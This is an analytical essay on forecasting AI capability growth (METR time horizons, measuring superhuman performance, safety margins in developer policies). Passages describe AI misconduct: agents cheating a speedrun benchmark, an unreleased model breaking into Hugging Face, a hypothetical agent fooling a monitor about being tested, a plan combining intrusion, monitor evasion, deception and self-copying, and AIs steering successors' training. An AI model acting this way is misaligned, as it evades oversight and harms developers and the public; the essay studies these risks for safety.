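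It may seem odd that people could be 12 times as productive while progress only doubles. Cotra shows how both might be true. She treats a model's capability as the product of training computation and "compute multipliers", improvements that get more out of the same computation. The growth rate of capability, g, is then the sum of the growth rates of the two:

g = g_C + g_M.

If g doubles while g_C (the growth rate of computation) stays the same, g_M must increase by a factor of 2 + g_C/g_M, with both rates at their original values. That factor is 3 if computation and multipliers originally contributed equally, and 2.5 if computation contributed half as much as multipliers. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

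Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In her simple model, labour and experiments are equally important, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. To make discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power, a company needs four to nine times as much effective labour. After several months at that pace, the easier discoveries are gone, and the requirement rises to perhaps ten times as much.

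The result is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the agreement proves little. Cotra assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, so the calculation can't test whether it did. The result also depends on labour's share of research output. If labour counted for two thirds instead of half, a threefold rise in discoveries would need only about five times as much labour. The calculation does show that the survey figure is compatible with a doubling of progress.

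### Steady growth, a change of pace or an artefact

The simplest reading of the whole record is that capability has always grown exponentially and the apparent changes of pace are noise. METR took this view of its 2025 results, which it found consistent with the historical trend. A defender of this reading can add that analysts chose the dates of the breaks after seeing the data. Almost any series of a dozen record-setting models will have a stretch that looks steeper than the rest.

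But the time horizon and the ECI use different methods, and both trends became steeper at about the same time. They share some models and probably some biases, so they aren't fully independent. Even so, a single seven-month doubling time since 2019 now looks like the least likely of the three readings. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since extended METR's measurements with harder tasks.

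If the pace did change, it may have changed once at each leading company, as the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. OpenAI's models led the field at the time, so the overall frontier advanced at their rate. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement doubled, and Anthropic then caught up. The frontier as a whole did not double its pace twice. METR may therefore have observed the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year later, rather than the effect of AI agents doing research.

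This would explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers are included, and why the best public ECI score has risen at a nearly constant rate since 2024. It explains the timing less well, because Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. METR also says that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has sustained the faster pace since then. Anthropic removed the section of METR's report containing the evidence that might settle this disagreement.

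The cause of a steeper line matters for forecasting. If one company adopts a new training method late, its line would get steeper once and could then stay straight for years. If AI is speeding up the work of improving AI, each better model could make the line steeper again.

The third reading is that the curves measure something other than useful ability. Benchmarks favour work that a computer can score, and developers train heavily on that kind of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between such curves and real work is growing. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle 80% of the time in the company's own research grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

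OpenAI's figures look different at lower success rates. In March, its agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, and in October they succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. They did better on tasks twice as long, so the length they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. A rougher calculation from the same four groups of tasks, using METR's type of curve, gives a doubling time of about three to five months, which is close to the benchmark trend.

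OpenAI cautions that changes in which tasks researchers delegated could account for part of this. It also reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose 62% from September to October, to $2,400, so the way people used them was changing. Still, the figures suggest that benchmarks overstate how much models can do in real work more than they overstate how fast models are improving. Naam's 80% figures may have lagged because of failures unrelated to task length.

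Experienced forecasters missed the latest change. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, first author of the password-locked models study, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic put the figure at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment.

They now disagree about what comes next. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) is less certain in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks the assessment shows that AI is closer to automating AI research than he had believed, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments did not prevent the first doubling. Such a shortage could still slow later doublings, and some new algorithms may only work at scales that require much larger training runs. METR saw no evidence of a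 bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed data.

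## Measuring performance above human level

If time horizons keep doubling every few months, testers will soon have to measure work that takes people weeks and, in some fields, work that no person can do. The reassuring argument assumes that the best models are at most mildly superhuman, so that people can still check the models' work. Whether this assumption is true depends partly on what "superhuman" means.

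### What "superhuman" can mean

A model can be faster or cheaper than people without doing better work. Computers have done arithmetic at superhuman speed since the 1940s, and anyone with enough patience can check the results. Speed matters for safety mainly because there may be too much output for people to check. If a model writes 10,000 code changes a month and a reviewer needs half an hour for each, checking them all takes 5,000 hours a month, the work of about 30 full-time reviewers.

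A model can also beat the best experts at one task. Time's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* reports that in June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on a set of very hard science questions. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first model to outscore experts in the relevant fields. Most people didn't notice, because they don't do graduate-level science.

A stronger claim is that a model is better than the best people at most tasks, and benchmarks have gradually moved towards testing this. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) describes how older benchmarks compared specialised systems with ordinary people on tasks such as recognising objects in pictures. Newer ones compare general-purpose models with experts on problems that require specialist knowledge and complex reasoning. Karnofsky already found it hard to name mental tasks that AI systems could not do,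 or to build a test that would stay difficult for long.

Finally, people may be unable to check a model's work. This can happen even if the model isn't better than people at most tasks, because some answers are much harder to check than others. Nobody can find the prime factors of certain 600-digit numbers in a lifetime, but a computer can check a proposed answer with one multiplication. A forecast of an election ten years away is hard to assess in advance, even if it comes from an ordinary pundit.

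"Mildly superhuman" therefore describes both how good the model is and how well people can judge its work. The safety argument depends mostly on the latter.

### Why testers need people who can judge the work

When a program can't score the work, reinforcement learning relies on human graders. Clymer argues in his essay for Redwood Research that training can't bring out work the graders don't recognise as good. Suppose a model can plan a break-in in a conventional way that would succeed against 30% of companies, or in an unusual way that would succeed against 60%. If the graders usually prefer the conventional plan because the unusual one looks like a mistake, training will make the model propose the conventional plan more often. The testers will then underestimate what the model can do, and more training of the same kind won't help. Training may even teach the model to exploit the graders'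 errors, so that its scores improve while its plans get worse.

Graders can partly make up for this by taking longer, so Clymer expects models that are generally better than people to become a problem only when they are much better. But 1,000 judgements that each take a week would take about 20 person-years, and extra time helps only if the grader can eventually understand the work.

Demonstrations are likely to fail earlier, because a demonstrator has to do the work, not only recognise it. A person writing demonstrations for a superhuman model is like the weaker model whose demonstrations often failed to fully unlock the password-locked models.

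Red teams should remain useful for longer when the concern is human misuse, because the attackers are human too. If nobody on a strong red team can see that a plan is good, most criminals probably won't see it either. But a criminal can carry out a strange plan to find out whether it works, and a red team usually can't.

When the concern is the model's own behaviour, people have to guess which strategies it might use. Clymer imagines an agent that uses its vast knowledge of the internet to convince a monitor that it is not in a test, then does something unsafe without being flagged. It could do this while worse than people at most other things, so a red team may miss a dangerous strategy long before models are generally superhuman.

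Human judgement matters less when a computer can measure the result. For example, a computer can time a program even if nobody understands why it runs faster, and reinforcement learning can reward the speed directly. But developers can seldom measure the result of a dangerous task without causing the harm they want to prevent.

### How METR ran short of human comparisons

METR needs people to establish how difficult its tasks are, even when a program can score them. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five.

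Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. If METR wanted three successful attempts per task and half of all attempts failed, timing 20 such tasks would cost nearly $1 million. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up a month of their usual work to take part.

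Without harder tasks, the estimates become very imprecise. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and the longest tasks in the January suite take people only about 30 hours. The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5, worked out earlier, gives an idea of the problem. If stronger models had curves with the same slope, their success rates on 30-hour tasks would be:

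| 50% time horizon | Success rate on 30-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 30 hours | 50% |
| 60 hours | 60% |
| 120 hours | 69% |
| 240 hours | 77% |

Each doubling of the horizon adds only eight to ten points. METR would need more than 100 independent tasks of this length to measure a success rate of 60% to within nine points.

The long tasks added in the January suite helped for a while. On the old suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate, and on the new one it was 2.3 times. But Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and the upper end of its interval, 66 hours, was again more than four times METR's central estimate.

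In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the suite is saturated only because METR asks for 50% success. Models still fail often enough for the same tasks to measure an 80% or 95% horizon. Those horizons help show whether a model can do a job reliably. They are less helpful for arguing that a model is unable to do something, because an attacker who can easily retry may need only one success. Testers who want an upper bound on a model's ability still need tasks that it almost never solves.

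Measuring tasks by how long they take people also has a limit that more funding can't remove, because a task that nobody can do has no human time. METR can show that a model completes tasks that take people longer and longer, but not how far the model exceeds human ability. On many of METR's longest tasks, more than half of the human attempts failed, so a model that solves one of these tasks half the time already succeeds more often than METR's contractors did.

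In early 2026, a METR employee's post, *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, described agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a very large game. The results were imperfect, but these projects would take a person weeks or months. The employee thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and expected METR to struggle to create similar software tasks hard enough to measure them.

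### METR's update of November 2026

In results METR published on 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and found that these abilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. They added tasks they estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended and require judgement.

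Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow about tenfold a year (2 to the power of 12/3.6). This is somewhat slower than the 17-fold yearly growth implied by METR's January estimate for the period since 2024, but still much faster than the long-run rate since 2019.

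A rough check gives a similar answer. Time horizons rose from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours for Astra in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months. The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the agreement may be partly luck.

The one-week horizon (40 hours) is much less certain than the doubling time. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although many of those times are rough. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the confidence intervals of the horizons widened by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which would turn 40 hours into 51 to 59. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,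 so 40 hours could become 17 or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the doubling time. If METR gave harder tasks to better programmers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones. For example, a task recorded as 30 hours might have taken the people who timed the easy tasks 60 hours. Recent models' horizons depend on the long tasks, so those models would have improved more than the graph shows, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data that would settle this. The analysis needs an independent check because it comes from a single blogger and AI wrote almost all of the code.

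Models did much worse on the tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

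One likely reason is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded. Tests can check a program within seconds, but a new research direction may take months to prove worthwhile. This makes it hard to know whether the models lack judgement or whether developers have not yet found a way to bring it out.

METR's researchers could grade the evaluation designs with some confidence because they were better at designing evaluations than the models. This kind of grading becomes less reliable as models catch up. If the correct mark for a philosophical argument is the average mark that experts give it, a model with better judgement than the experts loses points whenever it disagrees with them.

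### Contests between models

Chess programs passed the best human players long ago, but people can still measure how much stronger each new program is. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* explains how the method of measurement had to change. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded the moves of Mac Hack VI, which won some tournaments but could not compete with grandmasters. Their grades would have ranked programs well for decades. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the winning ones, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless.

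Chess programs play one another instead, and a rating system turns the results into a scale. In the Elo system, a player who is rated d points above an opponent should average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Suppose one program is 800 points above the human champion and another is 1,200 above. The first should score about 99 points in 100 games against the champion, and the second 99.9, so these games hardly separate them. In 100 games against each other, the stronger program should score about 91. Ratings of this kind are how Manheim knows that chess programs did not become far better than the best people until about a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997.

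The method needs a contest with a clear winner, and Manheim argues that most fields have nothing comparable. In medicine, a model might detect a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan. If the doctors' opinion is the answer key, this correct detection counts as an error. Somebody might discover the mistake when the tumour becomes visible a year later, but only if they check the earlier result. Treatments are even harder to judge, because if a model recommends a drug that seems wrong to the doctors, they will reject it and never learn whether it would have worked.

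Manheim concludes that people probably won't know when AI becomes superhuman in most fields. That seems too pessimistic for fields where people can measure the outcome and are willing to let the model act. A clinical trial could compare patients treated on a model's advice with patients treated on a doctor's. But the trial would have to follow the model's advice even when doctors consider it wrong, and an ethics committee might reasonably refuse to approve that. Driverless cars, which Manheim uses as an example, are similarly restricted. Accident rates show that the cars are safer than human drivers, but the cars have to obey speed limits, so nobody knows whether they could also drive safely at much higher speeds. Testers of dangerous capabilities work under even tighter restrictions.

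Some dangerous skills can be tested in a contest. One model can attack a simulated network while another defends it, or try to get a backdoor past a monitor, as in Clymer's sabotage example. The results have no human ceiling. However, a rating only compares the contestants. An attacker may rate highly because the available defenders are weak, so its rating would not show how it would do against a real bank's security.

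Evaluators can also measure persuasion without an expert judge. They could randomly assign volunteers to talk to either a model or an experienced campaigner, then compare how many in each group change their minds. If the campaigner persuades 10 in 100 and the model 25, the evaluators have measured a superhuman skill using ordinary volunteers, who don't need to recognise a good argument because the evaluators only count changes of opinion. The experiment would not test whether the model's arguments were true or measure how much more persuasive it could be with better elicitation.

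### Problems that nobody has solved

Mathematics offers another way to measure performance above human level, because people can check proofs they could not have found. Manheim therefore expects that people will probably notice when AI becomes superhuman at mathematics, for example because it rigorously proves things that people can't. Ordinary mathematics tests stop being informative before that point. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, so a stronger model could score only slightly higher. A collection of open problems leaves more room for improvement.

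Open problems make a poor scale, though, because nobody knows how difficult they are. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. Specialists have failed for decades to solve some, while others have received little attention. A model that solves ten may have done what the best mathematicians could not, or it may have solved ten that few people had seriously tried. Testers would need to know how much effort people had put into each problem, which is even harder to establish than the time a programmer takes on a set task. And a model that solves none of them could still be better than most mathematicians.

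### What the same improvement costs

METR has also tried comparing people and models by cost. Its *expenditure horizon*, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. The budget includes human labour, computing power for experiments and the cost of running the agent.

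METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods suggested that each 1% increase in speed took about 16 hours of labour, or about $2,500 by METR's estimate.

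An invented agent shows how the horizon works. At $2,500 per 1%, people improve steadily as they spend more, while the agent uses up its best ideas early:

| Budget | Improvement by people | Improvement by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 4% | 1.5% |

This agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. It is superhuman on a budget of $1,000 and far below people on a budget of $10,000.

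The real agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no genuine progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 of effort into the competition. The competition's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could be used in principle, but most were small changes to settings. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

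The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and METR did not test the strongest models available by the time The Decoder reported the results, or people and agents working together. Still, training time has two advantages for tracking models as they pass the human level. It can keep falling after the agents overtake the volunteers, and measuring it does not require anyone to judge whether an idea is good.

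The horizon would eventually stop being useful. If an agent achieved more than humans at every budget, its curve would never cross the human one and its horizon would be infinite. METR could instead report how much more humans would have to spend than the agent to achieve the same gain, as long as humans could achieve it at all.

### Whether an uneven model can be mildly superhuman

Current models are much better at some kinds of work than others. They can finish a week of well-specified programming but can't design an evaluation that METR's researchers want to use. In OpenAI's own research, agents succeeded at only 35% of tasks that involved launching a training run, compared with 79% for monitoring one. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis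 and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of the differences may come from the length of the tasks rather than the type of work, but an average over all the tasks would still describe few of them well.

The models in METR's original data tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so "mildly superhuman" could be a defensible rough description. But a program can score those tasks, most of which were in software, and results on the judgement tasks suggest that the pattern may not extend much further.

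The description is also risky because different safety questions depend on different parts of the profile. A model's ability to carry out a long plan by itself is limited by its weakest necessary skill. An agent that can write excellent attack code but can't choose a sensible target may fail unless a person chooses one for it. Whether people can catch a model doing something wrong depends mostly on its strongest relevant skill. A model that is mediocre at nearly everything could still evade its monitor if it were exceptionally good at hiding messages in ordinary text. Averaging each model's skills would make the first model look more dangerous than it is and the second look safer than it is.

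A developer who relies on this premise should therefore defend it separately for each skill. Checking works fairly well for routine programming and for mathematics with formal proofs, because programs and proof checkers do much of it. The best models still have worse research judgement than the people who grade them. The premise is weakest for skills such as recognising anonymous authors or fooling monitors, where models may have unusual advantages and nobody has a good human comparison.

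## Using the curve to set safety margins

A score describes one model on the day of the test, but a decision based on it must remain valid until the next test. METR's 2024 protocol therefore has developers adjust the score for further training and later elicitation before comparing it with a threshold.

### The margin calculation

With time horizons, the adjustment is a multiplication. The developer may proceed if

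S × 2^(t/T) × e < threshold.

Here S is the measured horizon, t is the time until the next test, T is the doubling time, and e is the factor by which later elicitation might raise the horizon.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. It tests every six months and expects better prompts, tools and fine-tuning to raise horizons by a factor of 1.5 between tests. If horizons also double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 3.17 in six months. Multiplying the two factors gives 4.76, so the measured horizon has to stay below 160/4.76, or about 34 hours. If the doubling time falls to 1.8 months, horizons grow by a factor of 10 in six months and, with the same factor of 1.5, the limit drops to about 11 hours.

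The formula gives these limits for other intervals:

| Time between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 97 hours | 88 hours | 73 hours |
| 3 months | 79 hours | 60 hours | 34 hours |
| 6 months | 59 hours | 34 hours | 11 hours |
| 12 months | 33 hours | 11 hours | 1 hour |

Doubling the pace lowers the limit by the same amount as testing half as often, so a developer that notices the change can keep its 34-hour limit by testing every three months. A developer that doesn't notice might test once a year, rely on the seven-month doubling time and approve a model at 33 hours. If horizons are doubling every 1.8 months, its newest models could pass the threshold after about three months, nine months before the next test.

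The formula also leaves out the uncertainty in S. The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, well under the 34-hour limit, but the upper end of its confidence interval is 66 hours, almost twice the limit. At the doubled pace, the limit is lower and even the central estimate exceeds it.

The factor for elicitation is probably the hardest to estimate. Eli and Joel, who researched this question for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to extrapolate compute-equivalent gains over time and concluded that the data were insufficient. They particularly wanted to know how well different techniques combine. If one technique raises a model's horizon by a factor of 1.3 and another by 1.2, the two together might raise it by a factor of 1.56, or hardly more than 1.3 if both fix the same failures.

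The two factors in the formula partly overlap. Testers obtained each point on the historical curve with the scaffolds of its time, so the doubling time already includes some past improvement in elicitation. Multiplying by e as well is cautious. But for a model whose weights the developer has published, e may need to be much larger than 1.5, because it has to cover years of elicitation work by other people.

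METR suggests that if a score passes the limit, developers will often do better to pause and build more precise tests than to pay for safeguards against a risk that may not exist. Because a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to get the answer it wants, METR wants independent experts to examine them.

### How developers time their tests

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, included an explicit margin. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2023 policy required the company to test every three months, keep a sixfold buffer and use 1% of compute for elicitation. Anthropic changed all three rules in October 2024. The new rules called for testing after a fourfold increase in *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements.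 The three-month schedule had led teams to run frequent tests instead of improving their methods.

Anthropic replaced the numerical buffer with informal estimates of how much future models would improve, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say how large a buffer should be. That is true, but a developer still chooses a buffer whenever it decides that a model is safely below a threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under the existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Without a number, outsiders can't check whether the company applies the same distance each time.

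The compute rule had an advantage over a fixed testing schedule because it required more frequent tests when progress sped up. In an example from the current policy, a developer's computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, the fourfold increase that triggers a test takes about seven and a half months. If the pace doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the rule would require a test after less than four months.

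Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic again publishes Risk Reports on a regular schedule, every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. For a model used only internally, it must publish this analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks.

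A safety margin helps only if the developer acts on it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, its commitments to delay depend on competitors. For example, if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic will hold back its own until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

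The latest complete version of OpenAI's safety rules is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a new procedure that divides development into three stages (research, internal use and public release) and requires a safety review before a model can move to the next stage.

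A developer that reviews its models at every stage doesn't have to guess how strong the next model will be before releasing it. But a model keeps improving during training, and it can do harm before anyone approves its use. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since cut its training systems off from the live internet, and it has its strongest models try to break out of those systems.

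Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into the thresholds of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1. The framework is designed to identify the levels at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. This version adds lower "Tracked Capability Levels", at which the company has to start a proportionate assessment and mitigation process.

A lower level gives the developer time to prepare, but how much time depends on how fast capabilities grow. Suppose the lower level were 40 hours and the critical one 160. They would be two doublings apart, which is 14 months at the old seven-month doubling time, about seven months at the recent rate, and less than four if the pace doubled again. A safeguard that takes nine months to build would be ready in time only in the first case.

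| Developer | Latest full version | When it assesses risk | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for much stronger or riskier models | No fixed number |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Before each new stage, under its November 2026 procedure | Evidence and safeguards at each stage |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Throughout a model's life | A lower level before the critical one |

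Anthropic has based one decision on the curve more than on measurements of any model. Its threshold for automated AI research can be met by a doubling in the rate of progress that the company observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published a system card stating that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, although it called this assessment uncertain.

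The two statements are compatible. Acting on the forecast gives Anthropic more time, but it also makes the decision depend on how good such forecasts are.

### How forecasts have done

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 looked too low after a month. On 14 January, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was real, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below 40 hours.

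Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra revised her forecast in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (also circulated as *I underestimated AI capabilities again*), and now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

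By September, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours. If horizons had risen steadily towards Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours, they would have reached about 15 by then, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.7 after less than nine months. A developer that had used it would have needed a larger margin than the 1.5 in the example just to cover the forecasting error. Her second guess may have been too high, because at 3.6 months per doubling, 40 hours in early September would become about 85 by the end of December. METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks, so neither comparison is exact.

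Cotra correctly expected exponential growth, but the projected time horizon depends heavily on the growth rate. Starting from a time horizon of five hours in late November 2025, a doubling time of 196 days gives about 21 hours by the end of 2026, while a doubling time of 89 days gives about 115 hours. METR published the 89-day figure two weeks after Cotra's January forecast.

GPT-6 Astra also moved well ahead of the earlier trend in how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning first. Developers care about this because their monitors read what the model writes. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes by this measure. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to locate its limit. One version of the estimate put its time horizon at seven hours, with no upper bound.

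The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 20 minutes, and they considered 15 to 40 minutes likely. Critics replied that nobody knew whether Astra would fail such tasks. This untested assumption changes the estimate by a factor of about 20, far more than any margin in the worked example could cover.

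Forecasts have occasionally been too high. Pimpale and colleagues' more optimistic forecast for SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 was about six points above the best score around that time, although the benchmark's faulty tests may have lowered the models' scores. In the other cases, experienced forecasters underestimated the pace, as Greenblatt did when he predicted how much AI would speed up research in 2026. These few examples can't establish a general bias, but they suggest that a developer should calculate its limit with the fastest doubling time that the data reasonably support, even if a slower one seems more likely.

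### Whether smooth progress gives time to react

Many people who are relatively optimistic about AI safety argue that smooth progress lets developers learn from failures. If each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, the first serious failures should be limited, and developers can fix the causes before a more dangerous model arrives. New frontier models are also expensive and improve gradually during training, which makes it unlikely that one will suddenly be able to overpower everyone.

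Events in 2026 partly support this. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious but not catastrophic, and afterwards OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and isolated its training systems. Anthropic reacted without an incident of its own. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

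Six weeks is a long time for a company whose American competitors are often only a few months behind or ahead, but at 3.6 months per doubling, it offsets only about 30% growth. The warning can also be short. In August, OpenAI concluded after only a few days of testing that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra.

### Abilities that are dangerous together

A smooth curve can also hide a fairly sudden change in what a model can accomplish, because a dangerous plan may need several abilities at once. The curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.5's results shows how large this effect might be. On that curve, the odds of success rise by a factor of about 1.5 with each doubling of the horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model would take about 26 months to go from a 5% to a 50% success rate on one kind of task.

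Now suppose that a plan has four parts, such as breaking into a network, evading a monitor, deceiving an employee and setting up copies of the model elsewhere. If the model has the same chance p of succeeding at each part and the parts are independent, the whole plan succeeds with probability p^4:

| Success rate for each part | Success rate for the whole plan |
|---|---|
| 47% | 5% |
| 84% | 50% |
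| 95% | 81% |

On the same curve, each part takes about 16 months to go from 47% to 84%. The plan therefore goes from almost always failing to working half the time in 10 fewer months than a single ability would. If the pace doubled, this change would take only eight months, and a developer that tests twice a year might see just one result in between.

In this example the change takes sixteen months, so gradual progress still gives some warning. But the example assumes that all four abilities improve together. One may lag far behind while the others become nearly perfect. The plan then becomes workable as soon as the lagging ability catches up, which could happen within weeks with a new scaffold or training method.

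Developers can reply that a lagging ability is obviously worth watching. METR's protocol proposes separate scores for skills such as social engineering and software development for roughly this reason. This works if the developer knows which abilities the plan needs and has good tests for all of them, but a developer could easily overlook an unusual skill. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its risk assessment that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

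Cotra points out that a month-long software project is much easier to divide between several people than an hour of debugging. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could split up a large project and others could do the parts, keeping careful records so that none of them needs to understand the whole. In the extreme case, models that reached 80 hours would soon be able to work on projects of any length, and a 160-hour threshold would give much less protection than the formula suggests. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task. Still, agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more planning and documentation than human teams do.

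### Models ahead of the public curve

Outsiders need a larger margin because companies use new models internally before releasing them. If those models are three months ahead of the public ones, an outsider who checks the public curve every six months has to allow for nine months of growth. In the worked example, this lowers the limit from 34 hours to about 19.

The developer can test its own unreleased models, so this objection applies mainly to regulators and the public. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outside evaluators can work with internal scores if a company lets them. Anthropic's 30-day rule also limits the delay for internal models, although the 30 days begin only when the company determines that a model could pose significantly greater risks. According to Mathur, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wants risk assessments to be mandatory before training or internal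 use, and wants evaluators to have access similar to that of employees.

### Failures that nobody can undo

People can learn from failures only if they can still correct them. Anthropic's policy describes a case in which they might not be able to. AI systems that do much of the work inside an AI company could manipulate how it trains their successors and the evidence it uses to judge safety. Even a model that couldn't take over anything itself could pass its aims on to a more capable successor, and the damage could become irreversible long before anyone noticed a failure.

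Optimists reply that developers can use each trusted model to check the next one. For most of its training, the new model is weaker than its predecessor, so the predecessor has a chance to catch problems early. People would only have to verify the first model directly and make sure that each step preserves what they verified. But after one undetected failure, all later checks rely on a model that nobody should have trusted. Human reviewers also still do much of the checking, and they don't improve with each generation of models.

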